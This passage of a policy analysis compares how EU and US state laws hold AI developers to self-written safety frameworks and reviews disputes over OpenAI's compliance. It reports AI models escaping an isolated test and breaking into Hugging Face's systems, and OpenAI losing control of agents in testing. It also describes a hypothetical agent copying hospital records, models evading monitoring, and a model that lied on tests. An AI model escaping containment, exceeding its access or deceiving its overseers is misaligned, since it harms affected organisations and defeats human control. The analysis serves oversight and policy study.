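The developer then has to add a *safety margin*, because its testers may have underestimated what the model can do, and the model may improve after the test. If the developer allows 5 extra attacks for underestimation and 3 for later improvement, the model counts as 34 + 5 + 3 = 42 and needs the stronger safeguards. If it allows only 2 for underestimation, the model counts as 39 and doesn't need them. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to allow for safeguards failing too, but the developer chooses its size. An American reactor operator also calculates its own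 margins, but the NRC judges them before the reactor can run.

Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to justify why its tiers keep risk acceptable. This justification is the hardest part to judge, because the Code has no equivalent of the British nuclear regulator's figure of one in 10,000. A developer may also express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so it could combine a precise test score with a vague account of what the score means. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives every signatory's full framework. It can compare them and should be able to spot a developer that is much laxer than the rest, but the comparison would not show whether all the developers are too lax.

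Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The measure has no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies both make some allowance for what rivals do. A developer could try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

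### What the AI Office receives

The Code sets separate deadlines for the framework, the reports on each model and news of serious incidents.

| Document | When the AI Office must receive it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| New framework | Within five business days of the developer confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before release | 1.1, 1.4 |
| Changed framework | Within five business days of the developer confirming the change | 1.4 |
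| Model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | 7.7 |
| Updated model report | Normally within five business days of the developer confirming the update | 7.7 |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Within five days of the developer learning of the model's involvement | 9.3 |

In its model report, a developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what could make the justification fail (Measure 7.2). The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to check some of the developer's interpretation against raw data.

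The developer can postpone a report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides a shorter interim report without delay. The interim report must still contain the justification for the risks.

The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a developer to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders may therefore have no test results they can use to check whether a model crossed a tier.

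### Changing the criteria

A developer can loosen its criteria without permission, but Measure 1.3 requires it to keep a changelog "describing how and why" it changed the framework, with a version number and a date. Once it has a model on the market, it must also review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The review must list every time the developer failed to follow the framework and explain why.

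Developers can still adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release, because Measure 1.3 sets no waiting period before a change takes effect. In the invented example, the developer could raise its threshold from 40 to 50 and tell the AI Office within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining the tiers in advance prevents such late adjustments. It may discourage them, since the changelog makes them visible and potentially embarrassing.

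The Code is stricter about changes to a model. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification must reassess the risks and update its report before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities haven't changed.

### If the criteria are too lax

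Suppose the AI Office thinks 40 successful attacks is far too high a threshold. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer to provide its documents and any other information needed to check compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. In principle, the Commission could rerun the 100 attacks and find that the model completes 60 when better testers use it.

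The Commission can request measures under Article 93, including restrictions on sales, withdrawal or a recall. But its general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, and does not mention Article 55. Before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict or withdraw a model must be "necessary and appropriate", but doesn't expressly require an evaluation.

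Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission rewrite the developer's threshold. The Commission could make the developer protect this model as though the threshold were 25, but the threshold in the framework would still be 40 for the next model. During talks with the AI Office, the developer can also offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that commitment legally binding. This is the closest European law comes to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

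As a last step, the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke its duties under the Act, refused to provide information or access, or ignored a measure that the Commission had requested. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

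For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is only €3 million, so the fixed maximum of €15 million applies, which is 15 per cent of turnover. Using the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If the larger developer's turnover was only €5 billion the year before, its maximum fine falls to €150 million, less than 1 per cent of its current turnover.

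Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, half of them from one model. Withdrawing that model would cost it about €167 million in sales each month, so four months of lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), predicting more corrective orders than major fines in the first year.

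Heavy fines for breaking self-set limits can encourage developers to set loose ones. Article 55 partly avoids this problem because it requires developers to mitigate the risk itself, so a developer that keeps to a reckless threshold can still be liable. But the Commission would have to prove that the threshold was reckless, and the law sets no standard for acceptable risk. A case against a developer that broke its own precise threshold would be easier to prove, so developers still have some incentive to write loose or vague ones.

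### The first four months

Before August 2026 the Commission relied largely on cooperation. In May it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to the company's cybersecurity features, while its talks with Anthropic had not yet covered model access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Officials said both companies later told the Commission about their models' break-ins at other organisations before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

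The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

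The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that she also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

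An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Its signatories, who include several campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, evidently thought the Commission still had to do more than ask questions. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

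Employees and contractors can report a breach anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. But the AI Office's complaints tool for the general public does not cover breaches of Article 55, as Help Net Security notes.

### Does review amount to prior approval?

In practice, a developer may treat the AI Office's review as a test it has to pass. The office receives the framework before the model is released, and a developer that is updating an existing framework may have been discussing it with officials for a year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release. Releasing a model after officials had objected would be a considerable risk, because the Commission could order it off the market and use the objection as evidence of negligence. Many firms would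 wait until the objection was resolved, even though the law doesn't require them to.

A developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its framework or model report. The Code defines a framework as "confirmed" once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures. If the company confirms a new framework two weeks before release and takes the full five business days allowed to send it, officials have about a week to read it. The full model report can arrive on the day of release.

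The second argument is stronger. Officials get early notice of a developer's criteria and can intervene, but the criteria can take effect without anyone outside the company judging them. How closely this resembles approval will depend on how quickly officials can assess a framework, which worried the Code's drafters. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, better pay and faster hiring. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

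The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These experts will help most if they find a bad threshold before the model is released. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if the developer has published the weights, other people can keep running their copies.

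## State laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks

American state laws require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and allow fines for breaking it, but each developer decides how strict its framework is. The European Commission can't rewrite a developer's threshold either, but unlike the states, it can order the developer to protect a dangerous model better.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law to hold AI developers to their own frameworks. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its text.

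### Who has to write a framework

The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes computing used for any later fine-tuning, and the threshold is ten times the EU's. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

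Only large frontier developers must write a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the Act sets no fine for smaller developers that lie. The revenue test also lags behind fast growth. A company whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2025 to $5 billion in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027.

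The framework must address *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The list leaves out harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code requires every signatory to consider.

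### Two thresholds that California would accept

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying safeguards according to the results
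- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure its own staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of using its models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

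The Act doesn't prescribe an answer on any of these topics. In the earlier invented test of 100 simulated cyberattacks, one developer could promise stronger safeguards for any model that completes 40 of them, and another could promise the same safeguards at 95. Both frameworks would satisfy the Act because both describe how the developer defines a threshold. If each developer then trained a model that completed 60, only the first would break the law by releasing it without the safeguards.

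SB 53 does not let the state reject a threshold as too weak. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", which would include a developer whose framework left out thresholds altogether. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives most of the reports, has no power to approve frameworks. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the Act's definitions, but only to those that determine which models and companies the law covers.

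The ban on false statements comes closest to checking the threshold itself. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If the second developer announced that its threshold of 95 kept the danger low, while its own scientists had told it that a model completing 60 could cause a disaster, the attorney general might have a case. But the ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could also publish the threshold without claiming it was safe.

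An employee could supply the evidence for such a case. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The second ground applies even if the company is following its framework. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, though other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

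SB 53 is therefore stricter than the Massachusetts toxics law, which never required plants to carry out their plans. But it lacks the duty that makes a British nuclear operator answerable for an inadequate safety case. Developers must still comply with other laws, and California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

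### Thirty days after the change

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get permission or give notice beforehand.

Suppose the first developer raises its threshold from 40 attacks to 70 on 1 March and releases its model, which completes 60, the next day. It can publish the new framework as late as 31 March. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice a change, but the developer could explain it four weeks later. A signatory to the EU's Code has to send a changed framework to the AI Office within five business days.

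The developer could promise more than this. If it promised in its framework to give the public 60 days' notice before loosening a threshold, it would break the law by ignoring that promise. But it could delete the promise first, and the Act would require it only to publish the deletion and a reason for it.

The duty to give reasons still has some value because a company must now put its reasons in writing, and it could violate the ban on false statements if they are misleading.

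### Incidents that nobody has to report

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
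- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

An AI agent under test might find an unguarded internet connection, enter a hospital's network and copy a million patient records, leaving the hospital with a $20 million cleanup but hurting nobody. The developer would have lost control of the model, but it would probably not have to report the incident. The first and third categories require death or injury, and the second seems to require harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth requires deception, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

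SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Engadget reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

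Other parts of the Act also focus on released models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but letting outsiders use a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A model that is never released may therefore never have a transparency report.

For these models, the state relies on summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries cover any assessment a developer makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. They are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. A developer could choose to report once a year, so an assessment from February might not reach the state until December. The developer doesn't need the state's agreement beforehand, though the state could argue in court that a yearly schedule was unreasonable.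 The Act also doesn't define "internal use", so a developer might argue that testing a model doesn't count.

The developer sets the limit on its own risk and, through the schedule, also helps decide how often it reports that risk to the state. British nuclear operators have a similar freedom when they identify in their safety cases which operating rules matter for reporting, but inspectors can visit the plant and read its records. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model.

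### What a million dollars buys

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to a missing document, a false statement or an unreported incident. Only the attorney general can sue.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that can count as large. That is like fining someone who earns $50,000 a year $100. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine is 0.005 per cent, or $2.50 for the same person. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be 600 times as large for that company.

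Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until a new filter is ready. The filter is four weeks late, and each week of delay costs $20 million in profit. If the developer releases the model anyway, it gains $80 million and risks a fine of $1 million, or $2 million if it also falsely claims to have kept its promise. The Act has no rule for counting violations. Even if a court treated each of the 28 days as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $28 million, which is still less than the $80 million gain.

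A maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely on its own to stop a company with billions in revenue from breaking its framework if it wants to. A public lawsuit might, because customers, investors and regulators elsewhere would hear about it. An advantage of the low maximum is that it gives such a company little reason to weaken its framework. Lawyers may still advise the company to promise less to avoid a lawsuit, or to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document.

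### New York asks for more detail

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version closely follows California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that it leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and has lower fines.

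The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten topics, so a vague paragraph about thresholds is easier to challenge. Internal-use reports are due every three months unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule. Large developers must also register with the office and pay its running costs, so the office doesn't depend entirely on the state budget.

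The office can make rules to carry out the law and can require more reporting, including about what happened after an incident. It could presumably use these powers to define the phrase "in detail", for example by requiring developers to publish the test and the score behind each threshold. The Act gives it no express power to reject a threshold, and a rule that set a minimum level of safety would be hard to defend under a law about disclosure.

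| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Internal-use reports less often than quarterly | Developer specifies a reasonable schedule | Office must agree | Developer specifies; the text also mentions the agency's agreement |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
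| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Express power to reject a threshold | No | No | No |

The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. But both states use California's four categories, so their officials would not hear about the hospital break-in either.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

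Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making it the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. AI safety advocates and industry both supported it, according to National Law Review (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety, and can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

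The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, describe any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this an "annual compliance audit".

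The auditor therefore has to judge whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. If a developer sets its threshold at 95 simulated attacks and releases a model that completes 90, the auditor should check that the developer ran the test, reported the score honestly and had the right people review it. If so, the audit will be clean. An auditor who thought the threshold reckless could perhaps say so in the report, but the Act doesn't require this opinion and imposes no penalty based on it.

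American meat inspectors were in much the same position, but their department could later find a plan inadequate. Illinois has given nobody the job of deciding whether an AI developer's framework is adequate.

Compliance audits are still useful. In July 2026 nobody outside an AI company could routinely see whether it had run the tests it promised or whether it had ignored a bad result. An auditor might have found Anthropic's lapses under its first policy before the company disclosed them. An auditor might also notice that a threshold was too vague to audit, which would put some pressure on the developer to write a clearer one.

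The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The ban on tying the auditor's pay to the audit's results doesn't remove this incentive.

### How audits disappeared in California

California nearly required audits first, through Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he feared its broad scope and strict enforcement could stifle innovation, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. The final version of SB 53 dropped the audits, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

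Broadband Breakfast gives no reason for the removal. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, writes that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 as a whole. Wiener probably gave up audits to avoid a second veto, since the same industry had objected to SB 1047, but this is a guess from the order of events. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, and the legislature returned to the subject of auditors later that year.

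### Evidence first, limits later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach and became the intellectual basis for SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of this approach. The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing the evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose what they are doing. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

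On this view, the lack of a minimum threshold is a reason to call SB 53 a first step, and the Carnegie team says explicitly that more should follow. A state that set a threshold today would have to pick a number with little idea what it meant. If it chose 40 simulated attacks and the test turned out to predict real attacks poorly, every developer would have built its safeguards around the wrong test. Ten published frameworks with different thresholds would at least let officials see which thresholds models crossed and what happened next.

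Critics of a law that sets no minimum standard can reply that the public bears the risk while officials collect the evidence. A developer with a reckless threshold can comply with SB 53 for years. The law may even favour that developer, because the attorney general can hold a more careful rival to its stricter promises. Requiring developers to follow their frameworks also doesn't make vague frameworks clearer, and Stelling and colleagues often found them vague.

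The case for learning first also depends on what the state learns. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, with companies' names removed. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those cases met the Act's definition of an incident, the annual report could omit them all. The company told the attorney general about them outside that reporting system, after a widely reported attack.

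SB 53 also provides for less verification than the slogan suggests. The Office of Emergency Services can read what developers send it, but the law gives it no right to demand raw test results or run its own tests. The Carnegie team accepts part of this criticism. It wants California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the report have since taken jobs where they could influence the outcome. One is now at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI.

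Congress could override these state laws before there is much evidence of their effects. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create a single national standard. According to National Law Review, the bill would require both risk-management frameworks and independent audits, so developers could lose their state obligations and still be audited.

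## Disputes over OpenAI's compliance with its own framework

California can fine a large AI developer for violating its own safety framework, but someone must first decide what the framework requires. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules several times in 2026, and much of the dispute was over what those rules meant.

### A coding model rated "High"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, and published its test results and safeguards in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests.

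The rating triggers several safeguards, including some against *misalignment*, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyberattacks, since a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's own controls.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group argued that SB 53 had made the promise legally binding. OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework and that it was confident it complied with the law.

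OpenAI's defence is a note in the system card, where it calls its own wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have *long-range autonomy*. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed to complete a cyberattack. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

Each reading has some support in the framework.

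| Part of the framework | What it provides | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a "High" cyber rating | Protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | Models that can bypass OpenAI's controls are a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards for a model rated High or Critical in any category | Either |
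| Arguments that such a report may use | The model can't carry out tasks autonomously | Midas Project's |

OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards are meant to address a risk the framework links to autonomy, so a model without autonomy doesn't need them. The third row could also help OpenAI. Taken literally, it covers every model rated High, but it appears in a list of responses to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI can argue that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

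The last row is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. If only autonomous models needed the safeguards, OpenAI would never have to write a report arguing that a model wasn't autonomous. The row makes more sense if every model rated High for cyberattacks needs a report, and showing that the model lacks autonomy is one way to pass.

Other readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the framework came out in April 2025, had already said that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project has the better reading, but that "probably" suggests the ambiguity existed before OpenAI relied on it.

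### Was the model autonomous?

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy on those substitutes and that the company's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges that Irregular, a security company, used to test whether it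 could plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex might be dangerously capable at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model was not autonomous because its tests hadn't shown that it was. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards. The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach the High level for cybersecurity by automating entire cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

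If the requirement did apply, OpenAI probably had not met it. The company was monitoring how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way a report on safeguards for internal use would require.

A developer also has a strong reason to conclude that a model lacks a troublesome ability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

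OpenAI wrote the clause, explained its meaning on the day it released the model, and judged whether the model met the condition. If a British nuclear operator put a second container in a glovebox limited to one and said the limit had only ever applied to full containers, an inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation could reject that explanation immediately. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute about an AI model before its release.

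The California attorney general could take the dispute to court. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 does not tell them to interpret safety frameworks the same way, though doing so would give developers a reason to write clearly.

A precise number would not have prevented every argument either, because a company can still decide which models the number applies to. Gallagher describes a framework in which xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Nobody disputed the score, but the company said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

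### The missing risk tiers

The legal position changed in May 2026, when OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. The document covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for each danger except manipulation, which OpenAI says it is still working out how to assess.

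The next accusation came in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised. According to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, Capital's Romanian account of the Fortune story, the group said OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

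OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that it publishes its results in system cards and frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remains its basis for managing the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices meet the rules.

The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, so anyone with both frameworks can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3.

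Loss of control is different, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. It tracks whether AI can speed up AI research, which is only part of the danger. The tiers for loss of control also depend on how well a model can work alone and how well it can hide what it is doing:

- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up.
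- **Tier 2:** the model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests.
- **Tier 3:** the model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

A developer might well prefer not to publish its model's tier. If OpenAI had put Astra in Tier 3, it would have been announcing that it could not reliably tell from its monitoring whether the model was under control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on misaligned behaviour and on how easily the model can evade monitoring, but the Midas Project complains that OpenAI did not use this evidence to assign a tier.

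OpenAI may not have promised to publish a tier, though the Midas Project's accusation suggests that it did. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It also says that the company records its assessment results in what California calls a transparency report, and publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports, so the Midas Project can argue that a tier is one of the results and should be public. OpenAI can answer that it promised to publish details but did not specify the tier.

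Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. Keeping them private would break its framework only if the Midas Project is right that the framework requires publication. Never assigning them would be harder to defend, because OpenAI had said it would review them before accepting a risk. The attorney general could find out which happened by demanding the internal records.

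The Midas Project also said, correctly, that without knowing Astra's tier, outsiders could not check whether it had the required safeguards. But a reader who knew that Astra was in Tier 2 for loss of control would still not know which safeguards OpenAI had to apply, because the public framework does not list them by tier. It states only that OpenAI matches its safeguards to a model's capability and use.

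OpenAI's reply about the Preparedness Framework is weaker because the company named a different document as its California framework. It says the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, but SB 53 requires it to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. A company with two sets of rules can use the detailed one to answer critics' questions about safety, then cite the vaguer one when a prosecutor asks what it is legally bound to do.

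Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Gallagher says the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, so the company could end the dispute over future models by deleting the tiers and publishing its reasons.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

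In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety specialists thought the models had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which should have halted their development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

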